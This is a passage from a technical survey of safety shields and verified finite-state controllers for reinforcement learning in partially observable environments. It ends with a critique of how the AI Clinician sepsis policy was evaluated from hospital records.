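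Policies that respond only to the latest reading are easier to find. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) proves that deciding whether such a policy can win is NP-complete, so a solver for logical formulas can search for one. Junges and colleagues run this search repeatedly. Each time their program finds a simple policy that wins from some supports, it stores the result as a shortcut, and later policies only have to reach a shortcut. The program also saves memory by storing only the largest winning supports. This is enough because an agent that can win without knowing which of five states it is in can also win when it has narrowed them down to two.

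One 6 × 6 maze in the tests has 37 states and about 1.1 billion supports. The program found about 41 million winning supports in 2 seconds. An ordinary model checker took 6 seconds on this maze but ran out of memory on an 8 × 8 version, which the program finished in 30 seconds. The search can miss some winning supports, which makes the shield stricter than necessary but not unsafe.

### Violations during training

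Carr and colleagues tested the shield on six simulated grid tasks. In *Obstacle*, the agent crosses a maze of traps and senses only whether it is on a trap, at the exit or neither. In *Refuel*, a rover with noisy position and battery readings must cross a grid without running out of energy. In *Evade* and *Avoid*, the agent must reach a goal without being caught by other robots, and in *Intercept* it must catch one. In *Rocks*, it collects rocks, some of which are dangerous.

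The team used five learning algorithms: DQN, DDQN, PPO, discrete SAC and REINFORCE. They counted violations for REINFORCE, which makes the actions in well-rewarded runs more likely. The counts are averages over the six tasks, with 5,000 training runs in each:

| Training method | Violations during training | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
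| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 runs | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually after 1,000 runs | 27 | 5 |

A run can include at most one violation, so about 63% of the unshielded training runs broke the safety rule. The zeros follow from the proof, because the simulator and the shield used the same model. They show that the software worked, but they couldn't have revealed a transition missing from that model.

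When the shield was removed gradually, the agents learned to avoid most of the actions it had blocked, but they still weren't safe without it. They averaged five violations per task, and one of the six tasks could have had many more. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield when a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

The shield usually also helped the agents earn more reward. Without the shield, an agent moving at random through the maze crashed after about 12 steps. With it, the agent reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it had successes to learn from. In *Avoid*, unshielded agents learned to stay in a corner that the patrols never visited. They lost one point per step for 100 steps and scored −100, while the best possible average was +991.

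The shield helped little in *Evade*, raising a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from 1% to 8%. The actions it blocked would rarely have caused a collision. In *Intercept*, DQN and DDQN had trouble finding the best policy even with a shield.

### Blocking actions or supplying information

A shielded agent can benefit from the set of possible states, called the belief support, as well as from having unsafe actions blocked. To separate the two effects, Carr and colleagues gave some agents the belief support as an extra input, with or without a shield. They call the component that supplies it a state estimator.

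The extra input from the state estimator helped. In the maze, where most cells look the same, shielded agents learned quickly with it and took about 2,000 runs without it. But a state estimator describes only where the agent might be now, so an unshielded agent still has to crash to find out which actions are dangerous.

In a further test in the maze, unshielded agents received the sensor reading, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would have allowed. They still did much worse than shielded agents that received only the sensor reading. In this task, at least, preventing crashes helped the agents more than giving them the information needed to avoid crashes.

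### Dividing a large grid into parts

Building a separate shield for each part of the grid can reduce the computation required. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) did this in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* for a robot that plans its route while moving. They begin with the room that contains the goal and find the positions from which the robot can win. They then use the entrances among those positions as targets for the neighbouring rooms.

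Sheng and colleagues' planner represents the belief by a sample of possible states, which can weaken the guarantee. In their example, the robot is in cell 2 or 3 of a row, a move east takes it one or two cells, and there is an obstacle in cell 5. The shield blocks the move because a robot in cell 3 could hit the obstacle. If the sample contained only cell 2, a check based on it would miss this danger. They acknowledge this risk and rely on a large enough sample.

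*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) adapts the idea to reinforcement learning. Each part of the model includes the states just beyond its border, so its shield can check moves out of that part. The agent may take only actions that every relevant shield allows.

| Task | States in the whole model | Time for one shield | Time for separate shields |
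|---|---|---|---|
| *Obstacle*, 6 × 6 | 37 | 1 s | 2 s |
| *Obstacle*, 10 × 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
| *Obstacle*, 20 × 20 | 401 | Over 28 hours | 1,605 s |
| *Evade*, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| *Intercept*, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Over 28 hours | 4,601 s |

The paper says that the method works in environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle, but its published sizes don't show this. The largest model with a stated size is about five times as large as the largest that a single shield completed, although the table gives no total for the biggest *Evade* grid.

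Neither kind of shield allowed any violations. During training, agents with separate shields succeeded in 75% of runs and those with a single shield in 90%; after training, both succeeded in 95%. Unshielded agents succeeded in 25% of runs during training and 40% afterwards. The violation counts for the unshielded agents are probably not new measurements, because they are identical to those in the 2022 paper, even though that paper averaged over six tasks instead of four.

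Combining separate shields can recreate the trap in the corridor. Suppose one part of the model contains the states with the obstacle on the left and another contains those with it on the right. Both shields let the robot advance from the entrance. At the bend, one allows only passing right and the other only passing left, so no action is allowed by both. The paper's theorem still holds, because it covers avoiding unsafe states but not reaching the target. With a 95% success rate, agents can't have got stuck often in these tasks, but a different division of the model could make it more common.

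### Several agents with separate views

With several agents, the safety of one agent's move can depend on what another does at the same time. Suppose two robots stand on either side of an empty cell, and each can enter it or wait. The only unsafe combination is both entering. If the robots can't communicate, their shields can't both allow entering. The designer has to decide in advance that, for example, the first robot may enter or wait while the second may only wait.

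In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) present a program that turns an engineer's description of safe behaviour for the whole group, such as a sequence of safe positions, into one shield per agent. Each shield tracks which situations the group could be in, given what its agent has observed. At each step, the program looks for the largest sets of actions, one set per agent, for which every combination is safe.

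In one example, two robots see nothing. Their readings never change, so a shield that used only the current reading would always allow the same actions. The new shields also track how far the robots are through a planned three-step sequence. A model checker confirmed that the robots could not collide or run out of allowed actions.

The team also tested random layouts with agents that chose randomly from their allowed actions. The results below are for 4 × 4 grids with nine obstacles. The cautious shield uses one rule for all observations, and the permissive one uses a separate rule for each combination of observations.

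| Agents | Shield | How far each agent sees | Collision | No safe action | All reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | – | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| 2 | Cautious | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| 2 | Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | Permissive | 0 cells | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 3 | None | – | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| 3 | Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

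The cautious shield prevented collisions mostly by keeping the agents where they were. The permissive shield did much better, but with three agents that could see only one cell, it ran out of safe actions in 41.4% of runs. When the agents could see two cells, this fell to 2.2%. The collision rate of zero has to be read together with the failure column, because a real system would still have to act when its shield had no safe action left.

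### When no action is certain to be safe

Sensor errors can also leave a single agent without a useful action. If the scan in the corridor shows the wrong side even once in a million scans, no number of scans reduces the support to one side. The shield therefore never lets the robot advance, which keeps it safe but useless. The detector at the school crossing, which missed one visible person in ten, would cause the same problem.

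*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* objects to support-based shields on similar grounds. If an aircraft taxis for unlimited time, its probability of leaving the taxiway is often 1, so perfect safety cannot be guaranteed. The paper's shield uses conformal prediction to produce a set of states likely to contain the true one, then allows only actions that the ordinary shield would allow in every state in the set. Raising the required reliability from 95% to 99.5% made the sets larger, so the simulated aircraft failed less often but had no allowed action more often.

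*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* uses probabilities instead of a fixed set. Its shield keeps a range of beliefs that fit the sensor's estimated error rates, and allows an action only if, under every belief in that range, the ordinary shield would allow it with at least a chosen probability. Suppose the scan is wrong 10% of the time, both sides are equally likely at first, and the chosen probability is 99%. After two scans that agree, the robot can be 98.8% sure of the obstacle's side, which isn't enough, but a third that agrees raises this to 99.9%, so the robot may pass on the other side. This assumes that errors are independent, but dirt on the mirror could make all three scans wrong.

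Both of these shields rely on the ordinary shield's answers for single states, so neither would stop the robot from advancing before it had scanned enough and getting stuck at the bend. A learning program might discover this problem on its own. Planning over beliefs would avoid the trap but take much more computation. Even the existing interval method was too slow for the largest test models, and a faster version based on sampling has no proof of safety.

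### Limiting the risk of a whole run

A shield that allows no risk can also reduce reward. In *Refuel*, the shield made the rover return to recharge whenever bad luck could have left it stranded. When runs lasted only about 13 steps, unshielded rovers did better because they took that risk and usually succeeded. The difference disappeared in longer runs.

Allowing a small risk instead is harder than it sounds. If the shield allows a 1% risk at every step, the bound on the total risk after 30 steps is 26%. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out that common probabilistic shields don't guarantee any limit on the risk over the whole run. They also prove that no shield can enforce such a limit without interfering with some safe policies.

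Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a shortcut that always causes a collision. The permitted risk is 50%. A policy that takes the shortcut only in the first room is within the limit, and so is one that takes it only in the second. A shield that blocks neither policy must allow both shortcuts, so it also allows a policy that takes the shortcut in either room and therefore always crashes. In the first room, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done in the second.

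Heck and colleagues decide in advance which risks to allow, for example the shortcut in the first room only. Their program builds this list from recorded runs. In their experiments, this allowed far more actions than the other shields that enforce the limit, but it may need many records. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds the limit into the learning problem, which is to find the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the limit. Users still have to choose the limit. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 in a slippery grid world with lava, and the choice determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava.

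### Learning the model for a shield

Every shield described so far needs a model of how the agent's actions affect its surroundings. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) assumes that engineers know only which transitions are possible, and it estimates the probabilities during training. The shield may be strict at first, and it adapts as the estimates improve.

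The method in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) can also learn which transitions are possible, if the user supplies a minimum probability for them, as Ashok and colleagues did for statistical model checking. It samples transitions from a simulator, builds an interval model and a shield, and then trains the policy. With too few samples, the intervals are too wide for any shield to meet the required limit. Because the sampling happens before there is a shield, doing it on a real robot could cause the accidents the shield is meant to prevent.

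*ProSh* (2025) works without a known model by giving the agent a risk budget, which is the expected cost it may still incur. Limiting expected cost gives a weaker guarantee than the support-based shield does, because some runs can exceed the budget if others stay below it.

All three methods are for agents that can see the true state. In the corridor, a program that tried to learn the model by counting transitions couldn't detect whether an unscanned obstacle had moved.

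## Recurrent policies converted into finite-state controllers that can be checked exactly

The shields in the grid worlds tracked hidden states for the agent. A policy can also keep its own record of the past. Engineers usually build such a policy as a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a list of numbers that it updates after each observation and uses to choose the next action.

Suppose the corridor with the hidden obstacle has a sign at the entrance, instead of the mirror, that shows which side is blocked. The robot can't see the sign from the bend. If each side is equally likely to be blocked, a policy that uses only the current observation collides in half of all runs, but a policy with memory can avoid these collisions.

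Memory also makes the policy harder to analyse. The Markov chain needs one state for each environment state if the policy has no memory, but one for every combination of environment state and memory if the policy is a recurrent network. With two possible observations at each step, there may be over a billion different memories after 30 steps, and the number can keep growing for as long as the system runs. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) states that computing such a policy's value exactly is intractable in general, so researchers estimate it from simulated runs. The paper's method, LEXPOP, trains a recurrent network, builds a much simpler controller that imitates it, and computes the controller's value exactly.

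### Which memories can occur

It is possible to analyse the network directly by asking whether any memory that a real history could produce leads to an unsafe action. Marzari and colleagues write this as

$$\exists\, h \in \mathcal{H}^* : f(h,o) \in \mathcal{Y}$$

where f is the network, o is the current observation, 𝒴 is the set of unsafe outputs, and ℋ* is the set of memories that real histories can produce. A single such memory counts as a violation, however unlikely the history behind it.

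ℋ* is difficult to describe. Suppose the robot's memory is two numbers, (1, 0) after one sign and (0, 1) after the other. A tool that computes a range for each number finds that both lie between 0 and 1. Those ranges also include (1, 1), which no history produces. If the network would act unsafely with that memory, the tool reports a violation that can't happen.

If such a tool finds no unsafe action within the ranges, there is none in ℋ* either, but it can raise false alarms. Dividing the ranges into smaller pieces removes some of these, but halving the range of each number in a 32-number memory gives about 4.3 billion pieces. Marzari and colleagues add that computing the exact set of unsafe memories would be intractable even with a perfect test for whether a memory can occur.

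### What no algorithm can do

Finding a good policy for a POMDP is harder still. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proved that no program can always decide whether a POMDP with no time limit has a policy that succeeds with more than a given probability. The same is true for avoiding unsafe states, for several measures of reward, and for approximate versions of these problems.

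The proof adapts an earlier result about probabilistic automata, which are machines that change state at random as they read a string of symbols. No program can always decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with more than a given probability. An agent that observes nothing can only choose a sequence of actions in advance, and that sequence corresponds to the string.

Checking a given controller is much easier if it has finitely many memory states. Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) note in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that the check then takes time polynomial in the sizes of the model and the controller. They also prove that if some policy stays safe forever with probability above a threshold, a finite-state controller does too.

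To see why, suppose a policy with unlimited memory stays safe with probability 0.75 and the requirement is more than 0.7. Apart from exceptions with probability zero, as in the theorem about robustly invariant sets, a run can stay safe forever only if it eventually reaches a belief from which some policy can guarantee safety. The probability that the run has reached such a belief rises to at least 0.75 over time, so it exceeds 0.7 after some finite number of steps. A controller can store the whole history up to that point and then switch to a policy that guarantees safety, which needs only finite memory.

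A program that tries every finite-state controller in order of size will therefore eventually find a safe enough one, if any policy is safe enough. If no policy is, the search never ends, and Madani and colleagues' result means that no program can always detect this case.

With a fixed time limit, the problem becomes decidable but remains hard. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) summarises the earlier results. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, and finding the best policy that uses only the current observation is NP-hard. Neither problem has a polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

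Some other lower bounds rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) gives an approximate planning algorithm for POMDPs whose observations are informative enough to tell different beliefs apart, and shows that the algorithm is optimal if the hypothesis is true. Its running time grows roughly like K to the power of log K, where K is the largest of the numbers of states, actions, observations and steps. This growth is faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential.

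In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm for 3-SAT. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, gives its running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), where n measures the size of the problem. The planning algorithm still works, but the argument that nothing much faster exists has lost its support, as has any other running-time bound that rests on the hypothesis. The refutation doesn't make planning faster in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input.

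Dobson and colleagues achieve the 2022 algorithm's running time for a wider class of POMDPs. They require a method that guesses the hidden state from one observation and is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state. If ρ is 0.3, the chance that 13 guesses in a row are all wrong is at most 0.7¹³, or about 1%. The planner can't identify which guess was right, but it can keep a probability for each recent step and approximate the belief from those probabilities. Random guessing among S states gives ρ = 1/S, so the condition is useful only if ρ stays well above 1/S as the model grows.

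### A controller with two memory nodes

A finite-state controller has a finite set of memory nodes. In node n, with observation z, it takes action a with probability c(a | n, z) and moves to node n′ with probability m(n′ | n, z). The controller and the POMDP together form a Markov chain, called the product chain, whose states are pairs of an environment state and a memory node. Its transition probabilities are

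$$P\big((s,n),(s',n')\big) = m(n' \mid n,z)\sum_a c(a \mid n,z)\,P(s,a,s')$$

where z is the observation in state s.

In an example with invented numbers, a two-node controller for the corridor starts in node 1, which stands for an obstacle on the left. If the sign shows the obstacle on the left, the controller stays in node 1. If the sign shows it on the right, the controller moves to node 2 with probability 0.96 and stays in node 1 with probability 0.04. Once in node 2, it stays there. The robot tries to advance at every step, but with probability 0.1 its wheels slip, so it stays at the entrance and reads the sign again. At the bend, it passes on the side that its node indicates with probability 0.99 and on the other side with probability 0.01.

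If the obstacle is on the right, the first step has four possible results:

| Next place | Next node | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bend | 2 | 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.864 |
| Bend | 1 | 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036 |
| Entrance | 2 | 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.096 |
| Entrance | 1 | 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004 |

The robot succeeds with probability 0.99 from the bend in node 2 and 0.01 from the bend in node 1. From the entrance in node 2, the probability is also 0.99, because the robot eventually reaches the bend in the same node. Let x be the probability of success from the entrance in node 1. Then

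$$x = 0.864 \times 0.99 + 0.036 \times 0.01 + 0.096 \times 0.99 + 0.004\,x$$

which gives x ≈ 0.955. If the obstacle is on the left, the controller never leaves node 1 and succeeds with probability 0.99. The average over both sides is about 0.972, compared with 0.5 for any controller with a single node.

This calculation has no sampling error and no time limit. For a larger model, a model checker such as Storm solves the same kind of equations, one for each pair of environment state and node. To compute an expected total reward instead of a probability, it adds the current step's reward to each equation. Volk and colleagues note that model checkers compute probabilities to within a guaranteed precision, so "exact" here allows for a small numerical error.

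### How LEXPOP builds the controller

LEXPOP first trains a recurrent network by reinforcement learning in a fast simulator of the POMDP. It rewards the network for reaching its target but doesn't penalise failure, because penalties usually made the network too cautious. It also discounts later rewards, although the property to be checked has no discount. These choices affect how good the network becomes but not whether the final result is correct, because verification uses the original property.

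The program then records about a million steps of the trained network's behaviour and builds a controller from them in one of two ways. One is Alergia, an existing algorithm for learning automata. It arranges the recorded runs in a tree, in which runs share a branch until they differ. It then merges points if the network's behaviour after them is not statistically different. In the corridor, it should merge all the histories with the same sign, however often the robot slipped, because the network needs to do the same thing after each.

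The other way is to train a surrogate, a second network that imitates the first but has only a fixed number of memory nodes. Training relies on small, smooth adjustments, so sudden jumps between nodes would make it difficult. During training, the surrogate instead uses a blend of nodes that gradually becomes closer to a single node. Afterwards, the program feeds the surrogate every combination of node and observation and records the probabilities of each action and each next node. These probabilities form the finished controller.

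Hudák and colleagues tested both methods on seven POMDPs and compared them with SAYNT, a solver that combines a search over beliefs with a search over controllers. Each method had about 30 minutes. The last three rows of the table give probabilities of success and the others give expected rewards, so higher is better in every row. Each LEXPOP figure is the average of the middle half of the results from ten training runs.

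| Model | States | SAYNT | Network, simulated | Alergia controller (nodes) | Surrogate controller (3 nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| Network, smaller | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
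| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

SAYNT did better than LEXPOP on the rocks model and about as well on the maze, but LEXPOP did better on the five larger models. The surrogate lost less performance during extraction than Alergia on the rocks model and both network models. It also let the team choose the number of nodes, which matters because larger controllers take longer to verify. In the worst case, verification took six times as long with Alergia's controller.

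A controller with only three memory nodes can still have too many rules for a person to practically read through. The evade model has 158,000 observations, so a three-node controller may need rules for 474,000 combinations of node and observation, which a model checker can handle.

Small losses in the table may also matter for safety. In the intercept model, the network's average simulated success rate rounds to 1.00, so it failed in at most about 0.5% of runs, while the surrogate controller's failure rate was about 1%. An exact calculation can also show that a controller isn't good enough to use, as with the drone controller, which succeeds only 58% of the time.

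### What the guarantee covers

The computed value applies to the extracted controller, not to the network it imitates. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a similar distinction in black-box checking, in which engineers learn a simple model of an existing system, verify that model, and then have to show that it matches the system. Engineers who verify LEXPOP's controller need this last step if they deploy the original network, but not if they deploy the controller itself.

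The controller can differ from the network because it has less memory and because it learned from a limited number of recorded steps. A situation that arises once in ten million steps would probably not appear in a million recorded steps. The controller would still have some rule for that situation, and the model checker would include that rule's effect, but the network might act quite differently.

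Most of the test models allow only certain actions in each state, and training and extraction handled forbidden actions differently. During training, the simulator replaced any forbidden action the network chose with a random permitted one. During extraction, the program removed forbidden actions before the network chose, which slightly changed the network's performance. The controller therefore imitates a modified version of the trained policy.

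A team that wants to use the network itself can still estimate its success rate by simulation. LEXPOP's evaluations usually include more than 2,000 runs, which is enough, by the formula used for Racetrack, to estimate a probability to within about 3 percentage points at 95% confidence. However, runs that haven't finished after about 600 steps are stopped and counted as failures.

The guarantee also depends on the POMDP being correct, because any condition missing from the POMDP is also missing from the product chain. A POMDP can represent a lasting condition, such as darkness on the taxiway, as part of the hidden state, but someone has to include it and supply realistic probabilities.

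If engineers extract and check many controllers and keep the best one, its computed value is still valid within the given model, unlike a confidence level from test runs.

### Several possible models

Engineers may not know which of several models is correct. A hidden-model POMDP is a finite set of POMDPs that share the same states, actions and observations but may differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. One of them is the true model throughout a run, whereas the opponent in the usual interval MDP can choose new probabilities in every state. The robust value of a controller C is its lowest value in any of the models:

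$$J(C) = \min_{i} V_i(C)$$

Suppose the obstacle in the corridor is on the right in half of all runs in one model and in 90% of runs in another. The two-node controller succeeds with probability 0.972 in the first model and 0.958 in the second, so its robust value is 0.958. It succeeds with at least that probability whichever of the two models is true, but this guarantee doesn't cover a third model in which the sign is sometimes wrong.

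LEXPOP looks for a controller with a high robust value by repeating four steps:

1. Train the network on a small set of models, which the program initially chooses at random.
2. Extract a controller from the network.
3. Find the model in which this controller has the lowest value.
4. Add that model to the training set and return to the first step.

In the third step, a program called PAYNT searches the models efficiently by using the similarities between them. After several rounds, the newest model receives about 60% of the simulated training, and each earlier model receives 40% as much as the one added after it. Training therefore focuses on the network's latest weakness but still covers the older ones.

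Hudák and colleagues compared LEXPOP with RFPG, an earlier method that adjusts a controller directly using calculations over the whole state space. They gave each method an hour. The LEXPOP figures below are for surrogate controllers. The drone row gives probabilities, and the other rows give rewards.

| Model | States | Possible models | RFPG | LEXPOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 294.68 |
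| Obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −218.29 |
| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −163.15 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, larger | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −170.53 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.79 | −86.86 |

RFPG did better on the two smallest models and LEXPOP on the larger ones. The differences were greatest for the drone and the moving obstacles, but RFPG was limited to one memory node there because its calculations were so slow. These results show that LEXPOP scales better, but not how good RFPG's controllers would be with more memory and time.

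On the drone model, adding random models to the training set instead of the worst ones made training unstable and led to a much lower robust value. The network could do well on the models it had trained on while its controller did badly on one of the others.

Extraction was also harder with many possible models, because the memory has to help identify the true model as well as the hidden state. On the larger avoid model, the gap between the network and the controller widened as the network improved. A surrogate trained with continuous memory instead of a few nodes performed about as well as the original network, so the restriction to a few nodes had caused the gap. Allowing more nodes might reduce it, but the product chain to verify would be larger.

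### Starting from a planner instead of a network

Chakraborty and colleagues' method, CPLUS, also produces a finite-state controller and checks it with Storm, but it uses a planner instead of first training a policy. Given a history, the planner simulates possible futures to choose the next action. The automata-learning algorithm L* queries the planner with selected histories and builds a controller from the actions it returns. Alergia, in contrast, learns from a fixed set of runs.

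If the controller isn't safe enough, Storm returns a set of unsafe runs whose combined probability is too high. CPLUS looks for a point in those runs where the planner would have acted differently, corrects the controller and checks it again. LEXPOP's procedure for a single model doesn't correct the controller in this way after a poor result.

In one example, a robot starts at the left edge of a grid four cells wide. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. It has to remain safe forever with probability above 0.7. The first controller has one node and always moves right. Storm computes a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, that four successful moves take the robot off the grid, far above the permitted 0.3. The planner would have moved up instead of making the fourth move. The corrected controller uses four nodes to count three moves to the right,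 then moves up and down between two safe cells that it can tell apart. The first three moves all succeed with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, so this controller passes.

CPLUS is certain to finish if the planner's policy needs only finite memory and exceeds the required probability by some margin. Otherwise, it may fail or run forever. The planner also discounts the future, so in the tests a collision 50 steps ahead counted about 8% as much as an immediate one. This can lead to poor long-term choices, but Storm's check has no discount and would reject a controller that was unsafe as a result.

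CPLUS did well when a controller needed many nodes. In a task where the robot has to move right 50 times and then down, it found a 53-node controller in 139 seconds, whereas PAYNT, searching through controllers of increasing size, found none in 10 minutes. CPLUS did worse on random 20 × 20 grids with a required safety probability above 0.5, where one node is usually enough. PAYNT solved four of the five grids almost immediately, and CPLUS solved none.

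CPLUS also slows down when there are many possible observations. The models in its main published tests have at most 66 observations and about 400 states, far fewer than LEXPOP's largest models. LEXPOP is therefore more practical for large models, although its controller may not meet the required threshold. Both methods need a complete POMDP before they start, including the probabilities of events that the policy can't observe.

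## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records: evidence from data with unrecorded causes

Nobody has a complete POMDP for a patient with sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Doctors treat these patients with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The best doses and timing are uncertain. Since a learning program can't try random doses on people, it can instead learn from the records of patients whom doctors have already treated.

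### The AI Clinician

In 2018 a team led by Matthieu Komorowski published the AI Clinician, the best-known policy of this kind. The team sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and used about 13,700 intensive-care stays to estimate how patients moved between them. Every four hours, the policy recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was 100 for survival and −100 for death, so the highest possible score is 100.

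The team estimated a median score of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors on 79,073 stays at other hospitals. The policy recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

No patient in either dataset had been treated using the policy. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) stressed in their reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that they had evaluated the policy only on past records and that it was "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment. The dispute is about how much such an evaluation can establish.

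### Judging a policy by other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a policy would perform from runs in which somebody else made the decisions. Here a run is one patient's stay. The usual method is importance weighting, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) explain in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. (Three of the AI Clinician's designers were among the co-authors.) It estimates the value of a new policy as

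$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where Rₙ is the outcome for patient n, π_e is the new policy, and π_b is the doctors' behaviour, which the analyst usually has to estimate. Suppose doctors give a drug to 20% of the patients in some state, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Each treated patient then has a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and represents four similar patients who went untreated. The untreated patients have a weight of zero.

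The weights multiply over a stay, which averaged 13 four-hour steps in Gottesman and colleagues' data. If doctors choose the recommended dose half the time, only one patient in 8,192 receives it at all 13 steps, and that patient counts 8,192 times. That patient's death or survival can then change the whole estimate. On these data, the plain formula gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

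Weighted importance sampling, which the AI Clinician's designers used, divides by the total weight instead of by N. This keeps the estimate within the possible range but introduces some bias, and it doesn't add information. A common measure of how much information remains is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_n w_n\big)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 3.9, not 100.

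Gottesman and colleagues used a simpler count, the number of patients with a weight above zero. They trained a policy with 750 states, like the AI Clinician, and tested it on 3,855 patients. On average, only 25 had a weight above zero. Those patients were also unusual, with stays averaging 3.7 steps. Even if all 25 had equal weight and were typical, five deaths among them would be compatible with a true mortality from 7% to 41%. A policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched more patients, but still only 167.

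Komorowski and colleagues defend their policy by noting that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors' decisions matched the recommended action. That is reasonable support for a single decision, but if the match rate were 5% at each step, only one patient in 400 would receive the recommended action twice in a row.

An analyst can avoid the weights by simulating the new policy in the model learned from the records. Gottesman and colleagues found that the resulting estimates were far too optimistic. With their discount on later rewards, a score of 50 would mean that nobody died, but the learned model predicted scores of 50 and even 70.

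### Why "never treat" scored well

The AI Clinician's designers built 500 versions of their model. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that in most of these versions, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors. Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same result in their own tests.

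"Never treat" scores well because only patients who received no drugs count towards its score, and they were mostly the healthier ones. Komorowski and colleagues agree, but reply that this can't explain their own policy's score, because that policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do.

The reply shows that the AI Clinician had not simply learned to do nothing, but not that the scoring method was reliable. The weights would have corrected for the difference in health between treated and untreated patients if the states had captured how ill each patient was and enough very ill patients had gone untreated. The high score for "never treat" suggests that at least one of these conditions was not met, and the AI Clinician's score depended on the same states and records.

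The low mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses for a learned policy. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, but the plots for random doses and for no treatment had a similar shape, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that usually recommends small doses looks good on such a plot.

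Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for one patient during many hours of low blood pressure. This is weak evidence about the original system, because they used different patients, one-hour steps and a single example. Their objection to the original's four-hour steps is stronger. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, a doctor can give a vasopressor, and the pressure can recover, all within one step. The summary of that step may then show a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor for no apparent reason, even though the original data included the drop that prompted the treatment.

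Sorting patients into states can lose information in the same way. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their sorting into 100 states with different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original policy on only 26% of treatment choices.

### A cause missing from the records

Some causes never enter the records. A doctor may notice that a patient looks grey and confused, treat more aggressively, and write down only the dose. The patient's unrecorded condition is an unobserved confounder because it affects both the treatment and the outcome. It can bias an evaluation even when there are plenty of matching patients.

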